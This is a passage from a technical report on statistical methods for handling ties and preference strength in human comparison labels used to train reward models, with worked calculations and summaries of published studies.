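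A separate band for each labeler would correct this, but it would require many repeats from each person. If the session error is estimated at 20, the 95% interval is roughly 14 to 36 with ten repeats and 18 to 22 with 300 (own calculation, assuming normal errors). Ten repeats from each of thirty labelers are therefore enough for a precise common estimate, but the estimates for individual labelers would be very rough.

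A compromise is to average each labeler's error variance with the group's, giving more weight to her own as her repeats increase. If the group figure counts as 20 repeats and the group's error is 20, a labeler with ten repeats and an apparent session error of 30 gets an estimate of 24 (own calculation). This is probably the best default for a team of regular labelers. For crowdworkers who each judge a few pairs, a common band is the only realistic option.

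The material can matter as much as the rater when setting a threshold. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100 and then named a winner or a tie. About half read the responses, and the others heard them in a synthetic voice. When people declared a tie, their two scores differed by an average of 3.3 points for text and 3.9 for audio. When they named a winner, the gap averaged 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio, with medians of 34 and 20.

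A band of ±20 would therefore turn about half of listeners' declared winners into ties, and a smaller share of readers'. Broukhim and colleagues sensibly recommend setting separate thresholds for text and audio, or keeping the scores as they are. The choice of voice may also matter. The most expressive voice they tested brought listeners' gaps closer to readers', but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

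The small score gaps at declared ties don't establish that a band of ±4 is wide enough, because raters chose a winner or a tie right after giving the scores and could easily make the choice match them. The analyst can use declared ties to learn which differences raters regard as equal at that moment, and a repeat session to learn which differences they can reproduce. A rater may sincerely prefer one answer by 10 points and prefer the other a week later.

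*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that one tie parameter is not enough to describe how often different pairs of chatbots tie. Giving every pair its own parameter risks overfitting, so the paper also proposes a smaller model in which a pair's threshold is the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. An analyst setting bands by hand could likewise use one band for each of a few broad categories, such as code and creative writing, instead of one for every kind of prompt.

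### Testing the band on other repeats

An analyst who tries ten widths and keeps the one with the highest agreement will choose partly by luck. She should set the band with some of the repeats and calculate its reliability on the rest. If all labelers share one band, she should hold back all the repeats from some labelers, to test whether the band works for people whose labels were not used to set it, but if each labeler has a personal band, she should hold back some of each labeler's pairs.

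The analyst can also use the held-out repeats to test the estimate of session error. If the session error is 20 points and errors are normally distributed, about 5 of 100 held-out changes should exceed 55 points. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent repeats), so this would suggest that the estimate is too low or that large changes are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The analyst should then look at the pairs with the largest changes before adjusting the band.

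### The Rao-Kupper model

When the data contain ties but no strengths, the analyst can fit the threshold with a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. As Chen and colleagues explain, Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. Their model is the familiar equality band with logistic errors. With Δ = r_A − r_B for the score gap, the probabilities are

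P(A) = σ(Δ − δ)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − δ)

P(equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

With Δ = 1 and a threshold of δ = 0.693, the probabilities are 0.58 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.27 for "equal" (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). Without a threshold, A would win 73% of the time. With it, A wins 79% of the decided labels, because the threshold turns a larger share of B's wins than of A's into "equal" labels (own calculation).

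This δ is relative to the noise in the labels, so it has no natural unit. The tie rate for evenly matched answers, (e^δ − 1) / (e^δ + 1), is easier to interpret, and is one third in the example. Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched answers tie half the time, which makes δ about 1.10. If all the noise were session error of 20 points on the slider, their threshold would correspond to a band of about ±12 points (own calculation). In a model fitted to many people's labels, the noise also includes disagreement between people, so a fitted δ can't replace an estimate from repeat sessions.

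Afsharrad and colleagues extend the same idea to graded labels by adding thresholds between "slightly better", "better" and so on. They prove that the thresholds can grow without limit, because once a model places every training label in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always improves the fit. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds during training. The size of a fitted threshold therefore means little unless the analyst compares it with the typical gap between fitted scores.

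They also tested whether the thresholds should be symmetric, so that A needs the same lead as B to win. Reward models with symmetric thresholds had the higher average in 10 of 12 comparisons with otherwise similar models. Symmetry makes sense when the letters A and B are assigned at random, but the order of presentation can still shift judgments. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second response slightly higher, by about 2.6 points in their fitted model. An analyst who knows the order can subtract the second response's average advantage before applying symmetric thresholds.

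### Davidson's alternative

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no perception threshold. Each answer has a strength λ = e^r, and the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

A : B : equal = λ_A : λ_B : ν√(λ_A λ_B).

The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths, and ν controls how common ties are. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out, evenly matched items tie with probability ν / (2 + ν). Setting ν to 1 makes this one third, as in the Rao-Kupper example, so the two models can be compared directly (own calculation):

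| Score gap (Δ) | Rao-Kupper: A / equal / B | Davidson: A / equal / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 51% / 31% / 19% |
| 3 | 91% / 7% / 2% | 79% / 18% / 4% |

As the gap grows, the tie rate falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model. The models also differ in how the decided labels split. Firth and colleagues note that Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds among decided labels, so A wins 73% of them at a gap of 1, however common ties are. In the Rao-Kupper model, A's share rises to 79% because weak preferences have become ties. An analyst who uses a band to remove unreliable labels relies on the Rao-Kupper model.

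She can test that account by randomly assigning labelers to a form with or without an "equal" button. If the button removes weak preferences, the stronger answer should win a larger share of the decided labels on the form that has it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 79%, she would need about 900 decided labels per form (own calculation).

Checking which model fits existing labels better is easier but can mislead. At a gap of 5, the Rao-Kupper model in the example predicts ties 1% of the time and Davidson's model predicts them 8%. If labelers skip a tenth of all pairs by answering "equal", ties will be common even at large gaps, and Davidson's model may fit better for that reason alone.

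The choice of ν may not affect the ranking of a few AI models. When every pair of models is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a system that awards two points for a win and one for a tie. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) also describes this property. The value of ν still affects the predicted probabilities.

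Anyone copying a tie parameter from another paper should check that paper's formula. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes Davidson's model as above, so ν = 1 means that evenly matched items tie a third of the time. Chen and colleagues put a 2 in front of ν, so the same value means that they tie half the time.

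## How the threshold changes consistency and information

A wider equality band leaves fewer decided labels, but labelers repeat the remaining ones more reliably. How much a developer gains or loses depends on how noisy the original labels were.

Suppose the lasting differences and the session errors both follow normal distributions with equal variances, so that the retest correlation (ρ) is 0.5. The table measures the threshold δ in standard deviations of the strengths from a single session. (All figures derived from this model are own calculations.)

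| δ | Identity rate | Reversal rate | Directional agreement | Kappa | Pairs decided in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 81.8% | 0.23 | 61.7% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 0.8% | 94.3% | 0.22 | 31.7% |

### Why the identity rate falls first

As the band widens, reversals become rarer and directional agreement rises, but the identity rate falls from 66.7% to 49.2% before it recovers. Without a band, a label changes only when the strength crosses zero. A band creates two borders, at −δ and +δ, and a small change in strength near either one can change the label. At δ = 0.5, about 44% of repeated pairs move between a winner and "equal", which outweighs the drop in reversals.

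The identity rate rises again as the band widens because most strengths then lie well inside it. The rate returns to two thirds at about δ = 1.1, when only 27% of pairs have a winner. At δ = 1.5, the rate is 81% and 13% of pairs have a winner. If the band covers the whole scale, the labeler answers "equal" every time, so the identity rate is 100% but the labels don't show which answers are better. Choosing δ to maximize the identity rate would therefore produce a useless dataset.

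Directional agreement is also a poor target, because it rises every time the band widens. It also becomes harder to estimate, because fewer pairs have a winner in both sessions. At δ = 1, only 13% do, or about 40 of 300 repeated pairs. Maximizing kappa would instead favor having no band here, because kappa counts every change of label equally. To choose δ, the analyst needs a measure that weighs the number of decided labels against how often they are right.

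### How much a noisy label is worth

The theory of random label noise offers such a measure. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) studied a simple model that learns to sort examples into two classes. Each training label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. If p is the probability that a label is right, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1 / (2p − 1)². They prove that no other method can improve on this dependence in their setting.

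The formula follows from adding up many small pushes on the model. If a perfect label pushes the model one unit in the right direction, a label that is right with probability p and otherwise pushes the wrong way gives an average push of 2p − 1. Over n labels, the pushes add up to n(2p − 1), while the random scatter caused by irrelevant differences between the examples grows only with √n. The squared ratio of total push to scatter is therefore proportional to n(2p − 1)², so each label is worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect one. That is 0.64 if the label is right 90% of the time, 0.25 at 75%, and zero at 50%.

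Because a band also reduces the number of decided labels, the measure for a whole dataset is

information = share decided × (2p − 1)²,

where p is now the chance that a decided label matches the labeler's lasting preference. A value of 1 would mean that the developer knew the lasting direction of every pair.

Das and colleagues assume that errors are unrelated to how close a pair is, which is unrealistic for preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyzes noise that is more common near the boundary between the two classes, and proves that the correctly labeled examples then tend to lie further from it. With this kind of noise, a band removes the labels most likely to be wrong. The yardstick is only approximate here because it uses an average p for labels of very different quality.

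Noise of this kind seems to increase the amount of data training needs without changing its general course. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels. The scaling trend found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. If the flips had been unrelated to closeness, the 300,000 labels would be equivalent to about 32,000 perfect ones by the yardstick (own calculation).

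### The best band at a retest correlation of 0.5

With ρ = 0.5, a strength of x in one session has the same direction as the lasting difference with probability Φ(|x|). Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Averaging over all strengths beyond the threshold gives

p = (1 + Φ(δ)) / 2.

The share decided is 2(1 − Φ(δ)), and 2p − 1 is simply Φ(δ), so

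information = 2(1 − Φ(δ)) × Φ(δ)².

| δ | Share decided | Decided labels that are right (p) | Value per decided label | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.43 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 84.6% | 0.478 | 0.295 |
| 1 | 31.7% | 92.1% | 0.708 | 0.225 |

The best band drops the weakest third of the labels and raises the information by 19%, so 1,000 labels with this band carry as much information as 1,185 without one. This gain is modest, and the exact width hardly matters near the peak. Above about δ = 0.87, labels with the band carry less information than labels without one.

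A label that is right with probability p has an edge over chance of 2p − 1. Widening the band removes the labels at its border, which helps as long as their edge is less than half the average edge of the remaining labels. At the best δ, the labels at the border are right 67% of the time, which is an edge of one third, and the remaining labels have an average edge of two thirds.

The same calculation can be used to compare the bands considered earlier for a slider with a session error of 20 points. At ρ = 0.5, the best band is about ±12 points. A band of one session error (±20) gives 0.277, which is still better than no band. The ±39 band gives 0.139, little more than half the value with no band.

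An experiment by Das and colleagues shows that a smaller, cleaner set of labels can also help in practice. They trained an image classifier on deliberately corrupted labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then retrained it only on the pictures for which its prediction matched the given label. At the highest noise level, this left about 31% of the pictures, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 57.8% to 63.8%. Retraining on the model's predictions for all the pictures raised accuracy only to 60.1%. The dropped labels may still have been useful, though, because they had helped to train the model that chose which ones to drop.

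### Weighting labels by strength

A band ignores a strength just below the threshold and counts one just above it as much as the strongest preference in the dataset. Giving each label a weight avoids this abrupt change. For any set of weights,

information = (average of weight × edge)² / average of squared weight.

A band is a special case of weighting labels, in which every weight is 0 or 1. The best weight for a label is its edge over chance, which is 2Φ(|x|) − 1 at ρ = 0.5. This weight rises from 0 at zero strength toward 1 for strong preferences. With these weights, the information is 0.333, which is 12.5% more than with the best band. Weights proportional to the stated strength give 0.318, which is also more than any band gives.

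The same trade-off appears in psychology studies that give everyone a cheap test and then take an expensive measurement of only the highest and lowest scorers. Fowler explains in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed* that comparing the top and bottom quarters can detect a relationship better than splitting everyone at the median, despite using only half the people. Using the actual scores within the extreme groups works better still, because treating everyone in a group alike discards information.

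Fowler also gives an example of discarding too much data. With 40 employees and a correlation of 0.36 between a test and job performance, comparing the top and bottom 30% has a 54% chance of detecting the relationship. Comparing only the top and bottom 10% lowers the chance to 36%, because the larger difference between the groups doesn't make up for having only eight people in the comparison.

Weighting is therefore the better default for a developer who has ratings of preference strength. An equality band makes more sense when the training code accepts only the winner of each comparison, or when the labelers' strength ratings are too erratic to use as weights.

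### How reliability moves the best band

| Retest correlation (ρ) | Best δ, in standard deviations of the strengths | Best δ, in session errors | Pairs kept | Information: no band | Best band | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 59% | 0.087 | 0.108 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 67% | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 78% | 0.497 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 84% | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.713 |

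As labels become perfectly reliable, the best δ shrinks to zero, because even weak preferences then point in the right direction. As labels approach pure noise, the best δ rises to about 0.61 standard deviations, which keeps 54% of pairs. The best band adds 24% to the information at ρ = 0.2 but only 8% at ρ = 0.9.

The best threshold, measured in units of session error, is about 0.61 for noisy labels and never exceeds 0.67, however reliable the labels become. An analyst can therefore estimate the session error from repeated pairs and set the threshold at 0.6 times that error, without knowing ρ precisely. This works only if both distributions are roughly normal and the goal is to learn the direction of preference.

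The same limit for very noisy data appears in two other fields. Keeping 54% of the pairs means keeping 27% at each end, and the "27% rule" has long been standard for choosing extreme groups in psychological testing. Cureton re-derived the rule in 1957 and found that the share rises to 33% at each end when scores are spread evenly over their range. The best share to keep therefore depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on reliability. If people use all parts of a slider equally often, the equality band may need to remove a third of the labels instead of almost half.

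Radio astronomers face a similar problem when they store a very noisy signal using only a few possible values. Thompson, Emerson and Schwab (2007) calculated how well such a record preserves the signal in *Convenient formulas for quantization efficiency*. Recording only whether the voltage is positive or negative has an efficiency of 0.637. Adding a middle value raises this to 0.810 if the cuts lie at ±0.612 standard deviations. For very noisy preference labels, the same formula gives the information from a band as a share of what the best weights would provide.

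Four levels have an efficiency of 0.881, and eight have 0.963. So if labels are very noisy, a form with a few well-placed levels of preference strength can provide most of the benefit of weighting without a 100-point slider.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The model discards "equal" labels, although a developer can train on them instead. It also assumes that asking for preference strength adds no noise and that a stronger preference is more likely to be right.

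Subtracting separate scores usually adds noise, as Shah and colleagues found. If it doubles the error variance, a retest correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33. Even with the best weights, the converted scores provide less information (0.216) than direct comparisons without a band (0.250). A developer shouldn't replace direct comparisons with separate scores just to set a threshold.

Misread answers are another problem, because a labeler who misunderstands an answer can give a wrong label with extreme strength. If 5% of judgments are misreadings that always fall outside the band, a threshold of δ = 1 raises their share of the decided labels to about 14%. A weighting scheme based only on strength gives these mistakes even more influence. The simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) test wrong labels on clear-cut pairs separately from random errors and errors that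 depend on the features of the answers.

The yardstick also counts a label as right whenever it matches the labeler's lasting preference, even if that preference is a habit of choosing longer answers. It gives every direction equal importance, so a mild preference for one phrasing counts as much as a strong preference for safe medical advice. The best band will be wider than the table suggests if large differences matter more to the developer, and it may be narrower if she mainly needs to rank good answers.

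### The value of near-ties

The label on a near-tie is not much better than a coin toss, so near-ties may seem like the least useful pairs in a dataset. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, accept that people label close pairs less accurately. In one of their examples with normally distributed answer quality, labelers get 67.5% of pairs right. If quality varies twice as much, the figure rises to 77.8%.

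Yet based on their analysis of reward models, they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an error of one percentage point in the win probability changes the estimated reward gap by only 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.11 at 90% and about 1 at 99% (own calculation). When almost everyone prefers one answer, the labels give little information about whether the gap is large or very large.

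These findings are compatible because the two measures capture different things. A single label on a near-tie is poor evidence about which answer is better, so it scores low on the information measure, but many such labels, split almost evenly between A and B, are good evidence that the gap is small. A band discards much of that evidence. The stronger answer also wins a larger share of the labels that are not ties, as in the Rao-Kupper example, so a model trained only on those labels will overestimate the gap.

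Small differences in quality matter most when a reward model has to choose among good outputs. Suppose a system generates 30 answers to a prompt and their quality is normally distributed. Two answers picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best two differ by only 0.43 (own calculation). A reward model can therefore be very accurate on random pairs and still be unreliable when choosing among the best answers.

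A band can also remove nearly all the examples of a particular kind of difference. Imagine that some pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, while in others both answers are correct and one is slightly clearer. On a slider from −100 to 100, the lasting differences are 75 points and 15 points, and the session error is 10. Without a band, the labeler picks the clearer answer 93% of the time. The table shows what happens to each kind of pair when the analyst adds a band (own calculation):

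| Band | Clarity pairs decided | Information from clarity pairs | Information from correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| ±6 points | 83% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ±25 points | 16% | 0.16 | 1.00 |

With the widest band, almost every remaining label is correct and would be the same in a second session. But that band also removes most of what the reward model could have learned from the labels about clarity, which may be the main thing left to improve once the language model rarely makes factual errors.

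The equality band reduces information when it is wide compared with the session error. If the session error were 40 points instead of 10, the ±25 band would raise the information from clarity pairs slightly, from 0.085 to 0.105, because the labels it removes would have been close to random. Copying a threshold from a noisier project can therefore discard informative labels from careful labelers.

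There is a reasonable case for caring less about near-ties, because choosing the worse of two almost equally good answers loses little reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) expresses this loss as regret, the difference in reward between the truly best answer and the one the model scores highest. Without any assumption about near-ties, the paper's upper limit on regret is proportional to the cube root of the model's squared error. If the best answer rarely has a near-tie, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1 / (3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when near-ties are rarer. With a squared error of 0.01 and α = 0.5, the limit falls from 0.22 to 0.10 (own calculation, ignoring constants).

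That result doesn't justify deleting weak labels. The assumption is about people's true preferences, and removing a comparison between two good answers from the dataset doesn't make the answers less similar. Mistakes that each do little harm may also add up if nearly every choice the system makes is between good answers.

A developer can test for this loss with a separate set of close pairs of good answers, each labeled several times to establish which answer usually wins. She can then train one reward model with the band and one without it, and compare how well they rank those pairs. An ordinary test set of decided labels would miss the problem because the same band would have removed most of the close pairs.

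## Training on equal and graded labels

The standard reward-model loss needs a winner and a loser, so an "equal" label doesn't fit it. A trainer can drop the pair, give it a target probability of one half, or treat "equal" as a third outcome with its own probability. With grades such as "slightly better", the trainer also has to decide how large a score gap each grade should produce.

### Three losses for an "equal" label

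Let Δ be the score gap r_A − r_B that the model currently predicts. If the trainer drops the pair, the pair adds nothing to the loss, and Δ depends only on what the model learns from other pairs.

With a target of one half, the loss is

L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ).

The loss for an "equal" label has gradient σ(Δ) − ½, where Δ is the predicted gap between A's score and B's. At a gap of 1, the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, so training narrows the gap. The gradient is zero when the scores are equal, and its magnitude never exceeds one half. A win for A at a gap of 1 has a gradient of −0.27, so one "equal" label almost cancels one win (own calculation).

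To treat "equal" as a third outcome, the trainer can use the Rao-Kupper probabilities. The loss for a tie is then

L = −log σ(Δ − δ) − log σ(−Δ − δ) − log(e^(2δ) − 1),

with a gradient of σ(Δ + δ) − σ(δ − Δ). If evenly matched answers tie half the time (δ = 1.10), the pull at a gap of 1 is 0.37, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. The loss for a win changes too, to −log σ(Δ − δ), and its gradient at a gap of 1 goes from −0.27 to −0.52. The model therefore pulls tied pairs together harder and also pushes decided pairs further apart (own calculation).

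Davidson's model gives a gentler loss. If evenly matched answers tie half the time, the probability of a win is σ(Δ/2)² and the probability of a tie is 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2). Apart from a constant, the loss is then exactly twice the loss that gives ties a target of one half, calculated at half the gap (own calculation). The two methods would therefore rank answers identically, with gaps twice as large under Davidson's model, unless something else in the training penalizes large scores. Whether ties are given a target of one half or treated as a third outcome can matter much less than whether they are kept or dropped.

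### A scripted labeler that answers "equal"

Much of the research on "equal" labels uses simulated labelers. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely copied set of them for testing how well simulated robots learn from preferences. Human feedback would have made the tests too slow, so a program compares two short clips of a robot's behavior by their true total rewards.

The program first discards the pair if neither clip reaches a minimum reward. If the clips' total rewards differ by less than a threshold, it returns the label (0.5, 0.5), which gives the reward model a training target of one half. Otherwise it picks a winner, and the researcher can add randomness or mistakes to this choice. The "equal" teacher uses only the threshold and makes no errors.

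According to *RIME* (2024), which uses the same teacher, the threshold is

δ = (clip length / episode length) × average return of the current policy × 0.1.

For clips of 50 steps, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average return of 400, δ is 2. When the robot improves to an average return of 800, δ rises to 4 (own calculation). The same pair of clips could therefore have a winner early in training and be a tie later.

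On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, "equal" labels were more useful than labels that always named the better clip. Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing clips for the teacher that gave "equal" labels. Picking the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about produced more ties than other methods, but also higher returns. "Equal" labels may help because a label that names the better clip, even if always correct, leaves out the size of the difference. When one clip is only slightly better, such a label pushes the two scores apart, while an "equal" label, with a target of one half, keeps them close.

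This teacher is still in use. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots to suit up to 100 scripted users with different tastes, such as a preferred running speed. To test their method with imperfect feedback, they labelled a pair of clips as a tie, with a target of one half, if the rewards differed by less than a tenth of that user's average clip reward. They also skipped some pairs, added random choices, flipped 10% of labels and gave extra weight to the end of each clip. Their method still gave users the highest average satisfaction in all four simulated settings, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ties.

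Scripted near-ties leave out most of what makes human ones difficult. The program checks the threshold before it adds random choices or mistakes, so it never calls a clearly different pair equal and never picks a winner when the difference is within the threshold. It would also give every tie the same label in a second session. A human labeler whose session error is as large as her equality threshold would call an exact tie "equal" 68% of the time and give it the same label in both sessions only 52% of the time (own calculation). People also sometimes answer "equal" to skip a hard pair, which the program never does.

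A more realistic simulation would add session error to the reward difference before applying the threshold, with the size of the error taken from repeated pairs. It should also include some skipped pairs labeled as ties.

### How many ties to include

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the target of 0.5 for "equal" labels on language-model responses. They derived it from the assumption that labels are right on average. Suppose a label of A counts as 1, "equal" as 0.5 and B as 0. If 80% of people prefer A, the average label should be 0.8. Labelers could produce this average by answering A 60% of the time and "equal" 40% of the time.

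The researchers simulated human labels in their experiments. They used a large reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer each response, then drew labels from those shares. They then trained two small reward models, based on Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons.

With only A and B as options, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. Adding an "equal" option raised it to 80.2% and 85.8%. Five-level labels gave 81.0% and 85.8%, and training directly on the estimated shares gave 81.9% and 87.0%. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point among the four kinds of label.

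These gains probably overstate the benefit of an "equal" button, because a human labeler who had one would still sometimes pick the less popular response. In the example with an 80% share, a simulated labeler with two options picks that response 20% of the time. When an "equal" option is added, the simulation replaces every such choice with a tie. The variance of the label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 (own calculation).

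In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, accuracy on RewardBench, and cross-entropy loss, which also penalizes overconfidence. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69.

| Ties | Llama: same dataset | Llama: RewardBench | Llama: loss | Gemma: same dataset | Gemma: RewardBench | Gemma: loss |
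|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Training with ties improved accuracy on the same dataset by up to about two points, but results on RewardBench were mixed, and most of the differences there were no larger than the variation between training runs. Models trained only on ties learned nothing useful, because they could minimize the loss by giving every response the same score.

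The change in the loss is much larger. Without ties, both models had a worse loss than a model that predicts 50% for everything, even though they picked the right response over 90% of the time. They were far too confident, as expected of models trained only on decided labels. A quarter of ties was enough to remove most of this overconfidence.

Every tie in this experiment replaced a decided label. If a developer who already has both kinds drops the ties, she is left with a smaller dataset. Liu, Pan and colleagues expect that to do even worse than the 0% row, which is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

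They also argue against modeling "equal" as a third outcome. A reward model only needs to score responses, so predicting how often people will call two responses equal adds a parameter to tune for no benefit. The argument for a third outcome is that training equal pairs toward a preference probability of one half can distort the size of the gaps between scores.

### Forced choices and shrunken gaps

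Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculated this distortion for labelers who have an equality threshold but must pick a winner. They assume that a labeler picks at random whenever she would have answered "equal". Each tie then adds half a win to both sides, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited data learns the gap

Δ′ = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))],

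where Δ is the true gap and θ = e^δ. If evenly matched answers tie half the time, θ is 3, and the model learns a gap of 0.77 instead of 1, or 2.54 instead of 3. The shrinkage can't exceed 0.51 (own calculation).

Labeling equal pairs by coin toss shrinks the gaps between rewards, but the larger gap stays larger, so the ranking doesn't change. The shrinkage matters when the size of a reward affects a decision, for example when a language model must trade a small gain in clarity against a risk of error. A target of one half removes the noise of the coin tosses but causes the same shrinkage, because it replaces each toss with its average. The Rao-Kupper loss avoids both the noise and the shrinkage if its threshold is right.

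However, this result depends on labelers choosing at random when forced to pick between near-equal answers. In the model of a lasting difference plus session error, a labeler who must choose still picks the answer she leans toward in that session. If the session errors are logistic, her choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and no shrinkage occurs.

To distinguish these cases, a researcher can take pairs that a labeler called equal and ask her to pick a winner in two later sessions. If her picks match about half the time, they are probably random. If they match 65% of the time, she had real preferences that the "equal" labels did not record.

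For datasets without ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the loss for the expected shrinkage. The correction works like a margin that depends on the predicted gap. If labelers do follow their leanings, the correction would make the gaps too large.

They also tested the third-outcome loss directly. Because they couldn't find or afford human labels with ties, they had open-source language models add ties to an existing preference dataset. On that dataset, fine-tuning with the third-outcome loss consistently beat using Bradley-Terry. This supports using the loss when ties are reasonably systematic, but ties labeled by a language model may have little in common with those labeled by a tired person.

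### Preference optimization with ties

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on pairs of responses. Each response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the two scores.

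Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO training for summarization and for translation from Chinese and French into English. For translation, the near-ties were the closest-scoring translations described earlier, and the clear pairs were the best and worst translations of each sentence. They had about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and about 800 of each for French. In summarization, about 14,000 pairs (15%) were ties.

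Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made performance worse on all three tasks. Ordinary DPO has no "equal" label, so one output in each tied pair was still labeled the winner. In translation, this was the output with the marginally higher automatic score. The result is evidence against forcing a winner on near-ties, but not against training on them with a target preference probability of one half.

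The researchers then replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses, which let them add the ties without the drop in performance. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the original one, even with ordinary DPO. If people are equally likely to prefer either response, the ideal DPO model keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in the original model, so a tie trains the model to leave that ratio unchanged.

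With the right loss, the ties did no harm and kept the model closer to its starting point, but better translations or summaries were not the main finding. The clear pairs were unusually clear, so the ties could add little information about which responses are better. Keeping the model closer to its starting point could still be useful, since it gives the model less opportunity to exploit errors in the labels.

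Their Davidson loss uses a tie rate of one half, so it is equivalent to DPO with half the β and a target of one half for ties (own calculation). Developers whose training code already accepts fractional targets can use it without writing a new loss.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the Rao-Kupper loss to a reward model for generated video. It sets θ = 5, so evenly matched videos tie two thirds of the time (own calculation). The paper's reason for using this loss is that Bradley-Terry models often give tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the tie-aware loss keeps those gaps near zero and preserves large gaps for clear wins. θ should match the tie rate on the form in question, so there is no reason to copy the value of 5 for text.

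### Learning the thresholds between grades

If labelers also record how much better an answer is, the trainer has to convert each grade into a form the loss function can use. Afsharrad and colleagues compared three common conversions against a model that learns the thresholds between grades from the data.

The margin method requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences, for example 3 points for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The scaled method multiplies the loss by a number that roughly reflects the strength of the preference, such as 3, 2 or 1. Both methods keep pushing the scores apart, however weak the preference is. The soft-label method gives each grade a target probability, such as 75% for "slightly better", which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10 (own calculation).

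In the threshold model, each grade covers an interval of gaps, and its probability is

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ).

Suppose "equal" runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and "slightly better" from 0.5 to 1.5. At a predicted gap of 1, the probability of "slightly better" is 24%. The loss for a "slightly better" label is smallest at that gap, so training on the label lowers a larger gap and raises a smaller one. An "equal" label moves the gap toward zero, and only the strongest grade raises it without limit (own calculation).

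The researchers trained three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two human-labeled datasets with seven grades. The table shows averages, calculated for this report, of the six results on each of two benchmarks. The threshold model in the table treats A and B symmetrically.

| Method | Loss when A wins | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | −log σ(Δ − m) | 75.4% | 62.8% |
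| Scaled (m) | −m log σ(Δ) | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label (p) | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds | −log P(grade) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

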